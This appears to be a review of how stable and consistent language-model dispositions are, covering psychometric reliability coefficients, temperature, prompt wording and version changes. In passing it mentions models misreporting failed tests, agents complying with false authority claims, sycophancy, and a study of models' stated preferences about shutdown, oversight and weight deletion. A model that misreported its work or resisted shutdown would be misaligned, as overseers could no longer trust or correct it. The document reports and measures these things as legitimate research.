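# Test-retest reliability and cross-situation consistency of language-model dispositions

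## What it means for a language model to have a stable disposition

Researchers have given large language models tests that psychologists and economists designed for people: personality and value questionnaires, and games in which each player's payoff depends on what the other player does. They often report the results as character traits, calling one model "agreeable" and another "cooperative". Such a description is useful only if it holds beyond the occasion of the test. Psychologists have argued about the same problem in people for most of a century, and the concepts that researchers now apply to models come from that debate.

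A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way under certain circumstances, judged by behaviour alone. Glass has a disposition to break when struck, even while it sits untouched in a cupboard. Likewise, a model may have a disposition to withdraw a correct answer when a user objects, even when no user is objecting. Dispositions are usually a matter of degree, since the behaviour may occur only some of the time in those circumstances. Saying that a model has a disposition implies nothing about whether it has inner experience.

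Personality is a more demanding notion. In *LLMs Aren't Human*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) list six characteristics that psychologists commonly require of a personality trait. It must be internal to the person, stable over time and consistent across situations. It must also distinguish one individual from another, influence behaviour and summarise that behaviour well. After reviewing the research, they conclude that language models do not fully meet any of the six requirements. But this conclusion applies only to an equivalent of human personality, and a tendency in behaviour can be stable or consistent without being a personality trait. The researchers also suggest looking for stable characteristics specific to language models, such as how strictly a model follows instructions.

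### Two questions about one tendency

*Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency of Affective, Behavioral, and Cognitive Responses* (Diener and Larsen, 1984) uses "stability" for responding the same way when the same situation recurs, and "consistency" for responding in a related way in a different situation. Suppose a model declares in every one of fifty trials that it would never misreport its work. Its declarations are stable, but they don't establish whether it would consistently report a failed software test as a failure. Assessing consistency, unlike assessing stability, also requires someone to judge which behaviours in the new situation count as expressions of the same tendency.

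In people, stability over time and consistency across situations are never wholly separate. Diener and Larsen point out that some time always passes between two situations, and that the situation always differs somewhat when a researcher tests people again later. With a model, a researcher can repeat a situation exactly by sending the same text again.

It remains unclear how much a situation can change before it counts as a different one. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) describes a test in which Oh and Demberg gave GPT models moral dilemmas and relabelled the two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". Many of the models' preferences reversed. A human reader would call that the same dilemma, but it was evidently a different one for the purpose of predicting the model's answer.

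### How an answer arises, and what a retest repeats

What a model writes depends on its weights, the text in view and chance. The weights are billions of numbers that developers adjust during training so that the model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a sequence. The weights normally stay fixed while people use the model. The text in view is all of the model's input, including the conversation so far and any hidden instructions from the company that runs the service. The model uses this text to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to them, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

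Temperature controls how much randomness enters each draw. The software divides every token's score by the temperature *T* before computing the probabilities, which raises the odds between any two tokens to the power 1/*T*. For example, if a questionnaire item has only two possible answers and the odds of "agree" over "neutral" are 3 to 1 at *T* = 1, the model agrees 75% of the time. At *T* = 0.5 the odds are 9 to 1, or 90%, and at *T* = 0.2 they are 243 to 1, or 99.6%. Twenty repeats at *T* = 0.2 would most likely give twenty identical answers, while at *T* = 1 about five of the twenty would differ from the rest, even though the weights and the question are the same. A report of "stable answers" therefore needs to state the temperature, whether one counts it as part of the system under test or as part of the circumstances.

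If the weights, the text and the temperature stay the same, so do the probabilities for the next token, apart from small numerical differences that arise in the computing hardware. Stability in this strictest sense is therefore almost guaranteed for the probabilities, and only the individual draws vary. Long answers vary more than this may suggest, because an early random word becomes part of the text from which the network computes everything after it. Most of what is worth finding out about stability concerns changes in the text or the model.

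Retesting a language model differs from retesting a person. People remember their earlier answers and arrive in a different mood. Diener and Larsen had students wear watches with alarms that went off at random times, so that nobody could prepare for the next questionnaire. A model doesn't need this precaution. Each session is a separate conversation, and its input contains none of the earlier text when it starts, so the five-hundredth administration of a test differs from the first only in the random draws. Within a session, the model's earlier answers become part of its input, so agreement between an early answer and a late one may come from that text rather than from a lasting tendency. Some chat products also store notes about a user and insert them into later conversations, so a new session can include information from earlier ones.

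Lin defines test-retest reliability as the stability of scores when researchers give the same instrument to "the same entity" on separate occasions. Researchers can safely assume that a student who returns after three weeks is the same student, but a company can change a model's weights or hidden instructions without changing the product's name. If the scores then change, the tendency may have been unstable, or the researchers may have tested two different systems. Lin counts differences between model versions among the artefacts that can be mistaken for evidence about a psychological trait. Researchers can remove this doubt by keeping their own copy of a model's weights, where the developer publishes them, and can reduce it by requesting a dated version from the provider.

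### Three kinds of measure

Most personality research on language models uses the Big Five, which describes people on five dimensions: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Respondents rate how well short statements apply to them, commonly on a scale from 1 to 5. Zierahn and colleagues quote the statement "I leave my belongings around". Agreeing with it lowers the conscientiousness score. They quote it because it makes no literal sense for a program that has no belongings, yet a model can still return a number, which is added to the total.

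Value questionnaires measure what matters to the respondent. The best known come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who distinguished ten basic values, including security, achievement, benevolence and self-direction. In one of them, respondents read a one- or two-sentence description of a person, such as someone who thinks it is important to be rich and own expensive things. They then rate how similar they are to that person on a six-point scale from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". A high similarity rating for this example counts towards the value Schwartz called power. Researchers usually compare each answer with the respondent's own average, because the theory concerns how each respondent ranks the values against one another.

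Economic games replace the question with a choice. In the prisoner's dilemma two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, and neither knows the other's choice in advance. A common version pays these points:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3 for you, 3 for the other | 0 for you, 5 for the other |
| **You defect** | 5 for you, 0 for the other | 1 for you, 1 for the other |

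Defecting earns 5 points instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Defecting therefore earns more in a single round whatever the other player does, but two players who both defect get 1 point each when they could have had 3. Any payoffs in the same order produce this dilemma, though for games of many rounds theorists also require that steady cooperation earn more than taking turns exploiting each other (here 3 points a round against an average of 2.5). Researchers measure a model's disposition to cooperate by its share of cooperative moves. In the repeated game, the model's input includes the earlier moves, so its circumstances in the tenth round differ from those in the first.

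Both sorts of questionnaire collect self-reports. The game records a choice, but there is reason to be cautious about treating that choice as real behaviour. Funder (2009), in *Persons, behaviors and situations*, complained that psychologists too often let check marks on a page or clicks on a screen stand in for behaviour with consequences. His complaint applies even more to models than to the people he had in mind. When a model plays for points, the word "defect" is just text, with no more consequence for the model than the word "agree". Output has far greater consequences when software acts on it, by sending a payment or deleting a file.

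### The dispute over human consistency

Psychologists measure consistency with a correlation, a number from −1 to 1. If people rank in nearly the same order for talkativeness at lunch and in class, the correlation is close to 1. It is close to 0 if their order at lunch doesn't help predict their order in class. For a long time researchers expected high correlations because they assumed that a friendly person is friendlier than others nearly everywhere.

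In 1968 Walter Mischel reviewed the evidence in *Personality and Assessment* and found little support for that expectation. In the passage that Funder quotes, Mischel proposed the name "personality coefficient" for the correlation of .20 to .30 that researchers kept finding between questionnaire scores and almost anything measured by other means. Richard Nisbett raised the upper limit to .40 in 1980. Many accounts extend the coefficient from the link between questionnaires and behaviour to the link between behaviour in one situation and behaviour in another. *The Person-Situation Debate*, a textbook chapter published by W. W. Norton, applies the ceiling of .30 or .40 to both. It is worth keeping these claims separate because a language model could do well on one and badly on the other. Some four decades after his book appeared, Mischel called its conclusions upsetting.

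Funder argues that a correlation of .30 is respectable. When half of all people show some behaviour, a correlation between .30 and .40 is enough to predict correctly whether a person will show it 65 to 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by guessing. He also notes that some of the best-known demonstrations of the power of situations have effects of about the same size. A correlation of this size still leaves many errors in judging one person on one occasion.

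Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that psychologists had been correlating single acts when they should have been correlating averages of a person's behaviour over many occasions. A single act depends on mood, accident and the details of the moment, and these influences cancel out in an average. According to Diener and Larsen's summary of his work, Epstein showed that reliability rises with the number of occasions averaged, for several kinds of response. If single occasions correlate at .20, a standard formula for averages predicts that two averages of twenty occasions each will correlate at about .83.

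Diener and Larsen collected 3,512 reports of momentary feelings from 42 students, who filled in a form twice a day for six weeks. Single responses were seldom highly consistent, but the students' average levels of positive and negative feeling correlated at .79 and .81, respectively, over three weeks. However, Diener and Larsen saw reason to expect feelings to be more consistent than overt behaviour, which depends more on what each situation rewards.

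Mischel and Shoda (1995) objected in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality* that an average also discards information. They drew on a study of children aged 7 to 13 at a residential summer camp. Observers watched each child for an average of 167 hours over six weeks and recorded behaviour in five situations: a peer teased or threatened the child, an adult warned the child, an adult imposed a time-out, a peer made a friendly approach, or an adult gave praise. Most children are more aggressive when teased than when praised, so the researchers expressed each child's behaviour relative to the group's norm for that situation. The resulting profile shows in which situations each child differed from the others, and how. One child was far more verbally aggressive than the rest when an adult gave a warning and less aggressive than average when a peer was friendly. Another child's aggression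 peaked when a peer made a friendly approach.

If behaviour were just a general level plus noise, these profiles would be random, and profiles from two separate sets of occasions would correlate at zero on average. The mean correlations were .47 for verbal aggression, .41 for compliance, .28 for whining and .19 for prosocial talk. Mischel and Shoda call such a profile an "if … then …" pattern (if this situation, then this behaviour). A child can be inconsistent across situations in the old sense and still be predictable if you know the situation.

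Funder doubted that if-then patterns should be so central. He cited a later study by Fournier, Moskowitz and Zuroff in which people's general levels of behaviour had a stability of around .80, but their individual patterns only about .30. He also warned that explanations can become circular, because situations can always be divided more finely, until saying that someone is dominant in business meetings explains only their dominance in business meetings. This danger is acute with language models, where every change of wording could count as a new situation with its own disposition. A pattern is useful when its "if" is a feature that recurs in many different conversations, such as a user claiming authority they don't have.

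The same stable disposition can produce very different error rates in different settings, which matters to anyone who relies on the record of an agent (a model that acts through other software). For example, an agent might handle 1,000 customer requests, in 20 of which the customer falsely claims to be a manager. If it wrongly complies in 18 of those 20 and makes no other mistakes, its record is 98.2% correct. At a help desk where half of all callers make such false claims, the same disposition would produce errors in 45% of cases. Asking the agent about its tendencies may not help either. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) observe in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* that, in practice, a model's statements about itself and its later behaviour rarely occur in the same conversation. How far a record supports a prediction depends on which situations it contains and on whether the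 provider is still running the same model.

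## How reliability is calculated for a language model

Every test score combines the result that the test gives on average with the accidents of one administration. Classical test theory, the oldest mathematical account of psychological testing, expresses this as a sum:

observed score = true score + error

A "true" score in this sense needn't be accurate. It is the average that a respondent would get over endless repetitions of the test, so even a badly biased questionnaire has true scores. If the errors are unrelated to the true scores, the variances of the two (their squared standard deviations) add up to the variance of the observed scores. Reliability is the part that comes from real differences between respondents:

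reliability = variance of true scores ÷ (variance of true scores + variance of errors)

The result ranges from 0, when all the differences between respondents' scores come from error, to 1, when none of them do. It also equals the expected correlation between two administrations with independent errors of the same size, because the two sets of results share only the true scores.

Repeating a questionnaire with a language model can mean randomly sampling new answers, reordering the questions or rewording them. The source of variation counted as error differs in each case, so one questionnaire can have several reliabilities.

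### A worked example on a 5-point scale

Suppose researchers repeatedly give several models an agreeableness questionnaire scored from 1 to 5, shuffling the questions each time. Each model's score varies around its own average with a standard deviation (SD) of 0.3, so the error variance is 0.3², or 0.09. If the models' averages also differ from one another with an SD of 0.3, reliability is 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.09) = 0.50. If the averages differ with an SD of 0.6, reliability is 0.36 ÷ (0.36 + 0.09) = 0.80, even though each model's score varies as much as before.

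Averaging over several orderings reduces the error. If one ordering has reliability *r*, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average over *k* orderings:

*kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With *r* = 0.50, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the average of four orderings a reliability of 2 ÷ 2.5 = 0.80. Calculating from the variances gives the same result, because averaging four independent errors cuts their variance from 0.09 to 0.0225, and 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.0225) = 0.80. Epstein's argument about averaging people's behaviour over many occasions rests on the same formula.

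| SD between models | Reliability, one ordering | Reliability, average of four orderings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.94 |

The formula requires independent errors. If a researcher runs the questionnaire four times in the same order, any effect of that order on the score is present in all four runs, so averaging removes only the effect of the random draws.

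The spread in one model's scores supplies only the error term, so a small spread is not a reliability coefficient. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) reports test-retest correlations between 0.716 and 0.931 for people. For four language models, it reports the variance of each model's scores over 100 runs, which is not comparable to those correlations. A model that answers "3" to everything has zero variance, but if the other models do the same, the test can't tell them apart.

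A perfect coefficient can also be uninformative. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a pilot in which a model graded 20 responses twice and gave identical scores both times, producing a coefficient of 1.000. That coefficient did not measure how well the model graded or whether rewording the grading instructions would have changed the scores.

A reliability coefficient also depends on which models are in the sample. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports correlations of at least .965 between repeated runs of a questionnaire written for language models. The paper cautions that this figure comes from repeated samples of the same 25 models and doesn't establish that the scales would work in a new sample of models. The same questionnaire could have a far lower coefficient in a sample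 of five closely related models from one developer, even if each model answered just as consistently.

For someone who uses only one or two models, the error SD is often more useful than the coefficient. In the example, it is 0.3 in every row of the table. Suppose two models' true scores differ by 0.3. If the errors are normally distributed and the orderings are shuffled independently for each model, testing each model on one ordering will rank the two correctly about 76% of the time. Averaging over four orderings per model raises this to about 92%. The coefficient is still needed to decide how far to pull a model's score towards the average of all models when predicting its next score.

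### Four common coefficients

Researchers use a test-retest correlation to find out whether respondents keep the same order when they take the same test twice. The correlation doesn't change if every score rises by the same amount. If three models score 2, 3 and 4 the first time and 3, 4 and 5 the second, the correlation is a perfect 1.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) can account for such a shift. It has two main versions, and *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health* (2025) uses both to compare human and machine graders. The consistency version measures agreement about order, and for the three models above it is 1. The absolute-agreement version measures whether the scores themselves match, so it counts the one-point shift as error and comes to 0.67. A researcher who wants to know which model is the most agreeable needs the consistency version, while one who plans to reject every model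 scoring below 3.5 needs absolute agreement.

Parallel-forms reliability is the correlation between scores on two versions of a test that differ in wording or order but are meant to measure the same thing. It shows whether the ranking of test-takers would hold if a different version were used. A model can answer consistently when the same version is repeated but inconsistently when the version changes. This may have been true of the GPT models in Oh and Demberg's moral dilemmas, where relabelling the options reversed many of their preferences.

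Cronbach's alpha requires only one administration. It measures how far the *k* items of a questionnaire move together across respondents:

alpha = *k* ÷ (*k* − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances ÷ variance of the total score)

If the items are unrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the item variances, and alpha is 0. If respondents who score high on one item also tend to score high on the others, the total varies more and alpha rises. Researchers use alpha to judge whether another set of similar items would rank the respondents the same way. Alpha also rises with the number of items. With an average correlation of .30 between items of equal variance, ten items give an alpha of .81 and forty give .94. The questionnaire for 25 models has alphas from .930 to .974. Alpha does not measure the effect of different instructions, and Lin warns that a shared bias towards desirable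 answers can inflate it.

Any of these figures may describe consistency within each model rather than differences between models. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) gave nine models a questionnaire five times in each of two languages. It correlated each model's answers with its own answers on a repeat, across items or across personality dimensions. A high value means that the model keeps the same order among its own answers, which is called ipsative stability. All nine models could score near 1 while giving identical answers, because they all agree with the flattering statements and reject the unflattering ones. Rank-order stability requires the models to differ from one another and to stay in the same order when the questionnaire is repeated.

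### Splitting the error into its sources

Classical test theory has a single error term, so a researcher who wants to allow for question order, wording and chance has to run a separate study for each. Lee Cronbach, Goldine Gleser, Harinder Nanda and Nageswari Rajaratnam set out an alternative, generalizability theory, in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972). The theory treats a score as one sample from all the scores that a researcher would have accepted in its place. The conditions that could have been different, such as the items or the wording, are called "facets".

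For a language model, a score is then a sum of many parts:

score = overall average + model + item + wording + situation + run + interactions

The model part is how far one model scores above or below the others across all conditions. The item part reflects that all models agree more with some statements than with others, and the wording and situation parts are also shifts that all models share. An interaction is a shift that differs between models. For example, if one wording raises the first model's score and lowers the second's, that is a model × wording interaction. The model × situation interaction corresponds to the "if … then …" profiles that Mischel and Shoda found in children. Differences between runs with the same model, item, wording and situation come from the random draws.

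Researchers estimate the variance of each part by testing every model under every combination of conditions. In the simplest case, with one questionnaire as a whole, several wordings and several runs of each, the coefficient for ranking models is:

model variance ÷ (model variance + model × wording variance ÷ number of wordings + run variance ÷ total number of runs)

Items and situations enter the formula in the same way, through their interactions with the model. The formula leaves out shifts that all the models share because they don't affect the ranking. When the level of the score matters, a second coefficient adds the variance from these shifts to the denominator. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) gives both coefficients, but its respondents are people, and the model that rates them is one of the sources of error.

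The coefficient changes with the conditions over which one wants to generalize. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models to think of uses for a plastic bottle, with ten different prompts and 100 runs of each. An automatic scorer rated the originality of the ideas from 1 to 5. Differences between models accounted for 40.94% of the variance, differences between prompts for 36.43%, the model × prompt interaction for 12.07% and differences between runs for 10.56%. Several coefficients follow from these four numbers:

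| The ranking of models should hold for | Data for each model | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| The same prompt, run again | 1 prompt, 1 run | 0.83 |
| Other prompts of this kind | 1 prompt, 1 run | 0.64 |
| Other prompts of this kind | 1 prompt, 100 runs | 0.77 |
| Other prompts of this kind | 10 prompts, 1 run each | 0.95 |

In the first row the prompt never changes, so the interaction counts as part of the real difference between models, and the coefficient is (40.94 + 12.07) / (40.94 + 12.07 + 10.56). In the other rows the interaction counts as error. Running each of ten prompts once reduces it to a tenth, but repeating a single prompt doesn't reduce it at all, even over a hundred runs. If the level of the score matters as well as the ranking, one run of one prompt has a coefficient of only 0.41, because the 36.43% of variance due to prompts also counts as error.

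These results apply only to prompts like the ten in the study, which ranged from a version with typing errors to one that told the model to adopt a highly creative persona. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, requires all variants of a prompt to measure the same thing. He excluded one variant from a multiple-choice test because it didn't tell the model to answer with a letter, and many answers were cut off before the model had given one. With the remaining four variants, prompt wording and its interactions contributed 2.7% of the variance of the average score. If he had kept the faulty variant and marked the cut-off answers wrong, the figure would have been 70%. Reports that models are unstable across wordings should therefore include the wordings.

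### Variance components for what models say they prefer

Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, applied generalizability theory to the preferences that models express about their own treatment. He tested eight models on 15 outcomes, including shutdown, human oversight and the loss of memory between conversations, and presented each outcome five times in each of five prompt formats. In one format, the model chose between two described states, and in another it predicted such a choice. In two more, a stated penalty rose until the model stopped collecting points, with the penalty described in numbers in one format and in words in the other. In the fifth, the model gave an exchange rate between outcomes.

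Three models, including Claude, returned too few usable scores, so the analysis covers five. Hung put the formats on a common scale by standardising the scores for each model and format. This removes any general difference in level between models and leaves only the order in which each model ranks the outcomes. The variance divided as follows:

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Outcome (shared by all models and formats) | 17.9% |
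| Outcome × format (shared by all models) | 29.7% |
| Model × outcome (the model's own preferences, whatever the format) | 2.7% |
| Model × outcome × format | 18.6% |
| Repeats | 31.1% |

The 2.7% is the share of interest because it measures the differences between models' preferences that hold in every format. With five formats and five repeats, the coefficient is 2.7 ÷ (2.7 + 18.6/5 + 31.1/25), or 0.348 when calculated from the unrounded shares. With one format and one repeat, it is 0.051. Repeating a single format could never raise it above about 0.12, because repeats don't reduce the 18.6%. Doubling the repeats from five to ten raises the coefficient from 0.348 to 0.378, while doubling the formats instead raises it to 0.516. Hung calculates that a coefficient of 0.80 would take about 38 formats.

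The figure of 38 is a rough estimate, because the calculation treats the five formats as random draws from a large pool when some of them are near-duplicates. The rankings of outcomes from the choice and prediction formats correlated at .99, and those from the two cost formats at .86. The choice format had no positive relation to either cost format (−.29 and .01). The study arguably used only three distinct methods, and a researcher who added other distinct methods might need more or fewer than 38.

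However, noise doesn't explain the main result. With the repeats left out, 87.6% of the variance specific to individual models depended on the format. When Hung ran the same analysis on 200 simulated data sets in which the format had no effect, the figure averaged 27.8% and never exceeded 44.2%.

Some outcomes had much higher coefficients than the average. Hung calculated the coefficient for each outcome separately and found 0.894 for differences between models in their preference about human oversight, and 0 for four outcomes, including the deletion of a model's weights. The coefficient would be 0 if all five models shared the same preference, because there would be no differences to detect, so a 0 doesn't mean that the models had no preference.

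Coefficients from so few models are also imprecise. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six models on four safety benchmarks, directly and inside three kinds of scaffold. A scaffold is software that passes a task to the model in steps or divides it among several copies. The coefficient for a combined safety score was 0.251, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.879. Hung calculated the 0.894 coefficient from five models and gives no confidence interval for it.

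Whether an interaction counts as error depends on the purpose of the measurement. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had 10 models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how exciting or how masculine a word is, with five repetitions. On average, 32.1% of the variance was agreement between models about the words. Another 16.9% was the model × word interaction, meaning that a model rated particular words higher or lower than its general tendency and the other models' ratings would predict. This 16.9% is error when estimating whether a model gives high ratings in general, but it can be used to predict how the model will rate a given word.

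Kriegmair and Wulff used only one set of instructions for each scale, so part of the interaction they found might disappear if the instructions were worded differently. But a model's deviations on one scale were easier to predict from its own deviations on the other 13 scales, each with its own instructions, than from other models' deviations, which is some evidence against this.

### What counts as the respondent

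All of these coefficients have differences between respondents in the numerator, so a researcher must first decide what a respondent is. In some studies of language models, the respondents are the texts that the models score. Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, had seven models score 1,946 transcripts of company earnings calls for qualities such as sentiment and uncertainty. The transcripts were being measured, so differences between models counted as error. The reliability of the seven models' average score reached 0.80 on ten of 13 measures for ranking the transcripts, but on only five for the level of the scores. A high coefficient in such a study means that the models agree, whereas in a study of dispositions, where the models are the respondents, complete agreement between them would give a coefficient of 0.

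When the respondents are models, reliability can depend heavily on whether each company's system prompt, the hidden instructions it gives its model, counts as part of the respondent. To extend the 5-point example, suppose the models differ with an SD of 0.3, reordering adds error with an SD of 0.3, and each company's system prompt shifts its model's score with an SD of 0.6. Reliability is (0.09 + 0.36) ÷ 0.54 = 0.83 if the respondent is a model with its system prompt, but 0.09 ÷ 0.54 = 0.17 if the respondent is the model alone and the result should hold under any company's system prompt.

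Researchers differ on whether to treat system prompts and settings as part of the model. Haase and colleagues argue that people use a service that bundles the weights with system prompts and default settings, so they attribute the effect of the whole bundle to the model. Messing treats the harness, the software that supplies an agent's system prompt and tools and keeps it working through a task, as another variation in the prompt. This choice mattered in his reanalysis of Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on command-line tasks. The published margins of error separated four of 16 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard, but the adjusted margins separated none once he allowed for models doing better in some harnesses than in others.

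The software around a model, called a scaffold, can have a small average effect even when it strongly affects individual models, because models can react in opposite directions. In Gringras's study, the type of scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation in results. Yet on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, a scaffold that split up each question lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 percentage points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

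Some researchers treat one model as a population. According to the review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), they calculate alpha across the model's answers to many variations of the prompt, whereas those who treat the model as a single respondent check whether its answers stay stable when the items or their presentation change slightly. Alpha calculated across prompts describes differences that the prompts produce, so it can be high even if the model has no stable level of the trait. Running one prompt 100 times does not produce 100 respondents either, because the runs differ only by chance. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, lists treating dependent answers as independent among the common failures in this research and asks researchers to choose the unit of analysis in advance.

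He also asks them to report the provider, the version and the date of the test. If a researcher tests one dated version, that version is the respondent. To generalize to everything sold under the same product name, the researcher would have to treat versions as another facet and test several of them, and even then the sample could not include unreleased versions. For someone deciding whether to rely on an assistant, the most relevant respondent is the dated version with the system prompt the company currently uses, and its coefficient applies only until the company changes either one.

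## Asking the same question again: sampling, temperature and time

The simplest retest is to send a model identical text in a new session. The answer can still change because of the random draw of each token, small rounding differences in the hardware, or an unannounced update from the provider. Running the test more times averages out the random draws but doesn't remove the effect of an update.

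### How random draws affect a score

A questionnaire score averages many answers, so it varies less than a single answer. The BFI-2, a common Big Five questionnaire, has 60 statements, 12 for each dimension. Suppose a model gives its usual answer to each of the 12 statements 87% of the time and the neighbouring answer 13% of the time. Each answer then has an SD of about 0.34 points. If the answers are independent, their average has an SD of 0.34 ÷ √12, or about 0.10.

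Actual scores vary by about this much or somewhat more. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* gave a Chinese version of the BFI-2 to ChatGLM3-6B, DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1-8B, 100 times each. On the 5-point scale, the SD of a model's scores ranged from 0.10 for GPT-4o's conscientiousness to 0.29 for Llama's neuroticism. The two large models, DeepSeek and GPT-4o, varied less than the two small ones on every dimension except extraversion.

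Lin suggests repeating a questionnaire until the 95% confidence interval extends no more than about 0.2 points either side of the average score. With a standard deviation of 0.29, that takes about eight runs.

Temperature can change the average of a model's answers as well as their spread. Suppose that at *T* = 1 a model answers an item with "3" 40% of the time, "4" 30% of the time and "5" 30% of the time. Its average is 3.9. At *T* = 0 the software always picks the highest-scoring token, so the model answers "3" every time and its average falls to 3. *Personality testing of Large Language Models* (Bodroža, Dinić and Bojić, 2023) cites an experiment by Miotto and colleagues in which GPT-3's personality profile changed with the temperature.

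Temperature makes little difference when a model gives one answer far more probability than the others. *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha, 2025) found this in two economic tasks with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the auction task, the model was a seller who set a minimum price between 0 and 100 in each of 60 rounds. The highest bidder won and paid the second-highest bid or the minimum price, whichever was higher. In the inventory task, the model decided how many newspapers to order in each of 30 rounds before it knew the demand. Each model played as 40 sellers, each with an age, gender and field of study taken from real people.

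Feng and colleagues ran every configuration three times. Minimum prices, order quantities and profits all correlated above 0.99 between runs. Prices and profits in the auction also stayed consistent at temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1, so the researchers reported results at a temperature of 1.

These correlations partly reflect the task. Average profit per round was between 33.0 and 34.5 for the three models and 32.8 for people, although average minimum prices ranged from 16.1 for GPT-4o to 27.3 for people. Feng and colleagues explain that profit depends mainly on the bids. Two sellers with quite different habits would therefore have strongly correlated profits if they faced the same bids. The minimum prices are better evidence of a stable tendency because the model chose them, though their correlation would not change if they all rose equally.

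A different measure of spread, the coefficient of variation (the SD as a percentage of the mean), can make stable answers look erratic. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues, 2026) used it to compare 22 models on 11 questionnaires in Russian, with three runs at each temperature tested. Averaged over all scales, it ranged from 7% for GigaChat to 34% for DeepSeek-V4. Scores were very stable on personality questionnaires and least stable on depression and anxiety scales. The researchers note that people's symptoms also fluctuate more than their personality traits.

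However, the coefficient becomes very large when the mean is close to zero, as it is for a model whose answers indicate almost no symptoms. If eight of nine runs score 0 and the ninth scores above 0, the coefficient is 300%, whether that score indicates one mild symptom or severe depression. Two models reached exactly 300% on at least one scale. Fedorinina and colleagues acknowledge the problem but point out that some scales with higher means also exceeded 200%. With nine runs or fewer, the coefficient can exceed 200% only if a single run contributes more than half of the total score, so one unusual run can explain those cases too.

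### What can still vary at temperature 0

Temperature 0 removes the random draws, but Lin warns that answers can still differ between requests. One reason is that computers round most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. In the most common format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A model's score for each token comes from billions of such operations, which the hardware divides among many processors. Providers also process requests from many users together, and the number of requests in a group can change the order of the additions.

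The resulting differences are tiny and matter only when two tokens are almost tied for the highest score, because rounding can then decide which one ranks first. This is unlikely for any one token, but the chance that it happens somewhere grows with the length of the answer. If rounding changed one token in 10,000, a one-token answer would be the same 99.99% of the time, but about 10% of 1,000-token answers would diverge at some point, after which the text may be quite different. A one-digit questionnaire answer can also change in this way if the model writes out a long chain of reasoning first.

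Response caches can cause the opposite error, making a model look more stable than it is. They store an answer and return it when the same request arrives again, so the model may have answered only once in a hundred "runs". Lin writes that OpenAI and Anthropic did not cache responses in this way at the time, but that software between the researcher and the provider might. He recommends switching these caches off or adding a unique identifier to each request.

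Researchers can't always choose temperature 0 in any case. It was unavailable for seven of the 22 models that Fedorinina and colleagues tested.

### Unannounced updates and hidden text

Answers can change at temperature 0 for several reasons, and Lin considers silent updates the greatest threat to reproducing a result. He advises researchers to use a provider's API, the interface that other software uses to send text to a model, because it lets them request a dated version. A chat website usually doesn't, and it may add hidden text such as a user's custom instructions.

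The effect of such hidden text is hard to isolate. Fedorinina and colleagues asked 15 people to complete the 11 questionnaires and then have their usual chatbot complete them, using a new chat for each. Across 40 scales, the correlation between a person's scores and the chatbot's ranged from .44 to .88. The chatbots may have adapted to their users, but a person's answers might correlate almost as well with a stranger's chatbot, because most people and most chatbots score high on certain scales and low on others. Comparing each person's scores with those of the other participants' chatbots would help to settle this.

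The same researchers found that models scored lower on hostility and aggression through the API than through the chat products. But they also gave different instructions. Through the API, they told the models to give the first answer that came to mind, while in the chat products they asked for an accurate answer about the models' current state.

Early studies repeated a test on different dates. *Assessing the nature of large language models* (2023) describes "fairly large" variability in GPT's answers to personality and self-esteem questionnaires. The model's self-esteem score was by far its highest on 9 June, but its score on 10 July was in the middle of the five. Either an update or chance could explain the change. Suppose random sampling gives each score a standard deviation (SD) of 0.1. With one run on each date, the difference between the two scores has an SD of 0.14, so a real shift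 of 0.1 would be impossible to distinguish from noise. With 20 runs on each date, the SD of the difference between the averages falls to 0.03.

Bodroža and colleagues noted that previous studies had not calculated any coefficient of stability over time. To provide one, they gave seven models six questionnaires, with 21 scales in all, and repeated them five days later. They tested GPT-3 in December 2022 and the other models in June 2024, telling each to pretend to be human. For each scale, they compared a model's answers to the individual items from the two dates. The coefficients therefore measure stability within each model (ipsative stability), not whether the models kept their order relative to one another.

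Results differed widely between models. Agreement was at least fair, with a confidence interval that excluded zero, on 17 of the 21 scales for Llama 3, 16 for GPT-4o and 14 for GPT-3.5, but only six for GPT-4 and five for Gemini. Scimex's *Do chatbots have distinct, reliable personalities?*, a press release for the study, presented this as a difference in how reliable the chatbots' personalities are.

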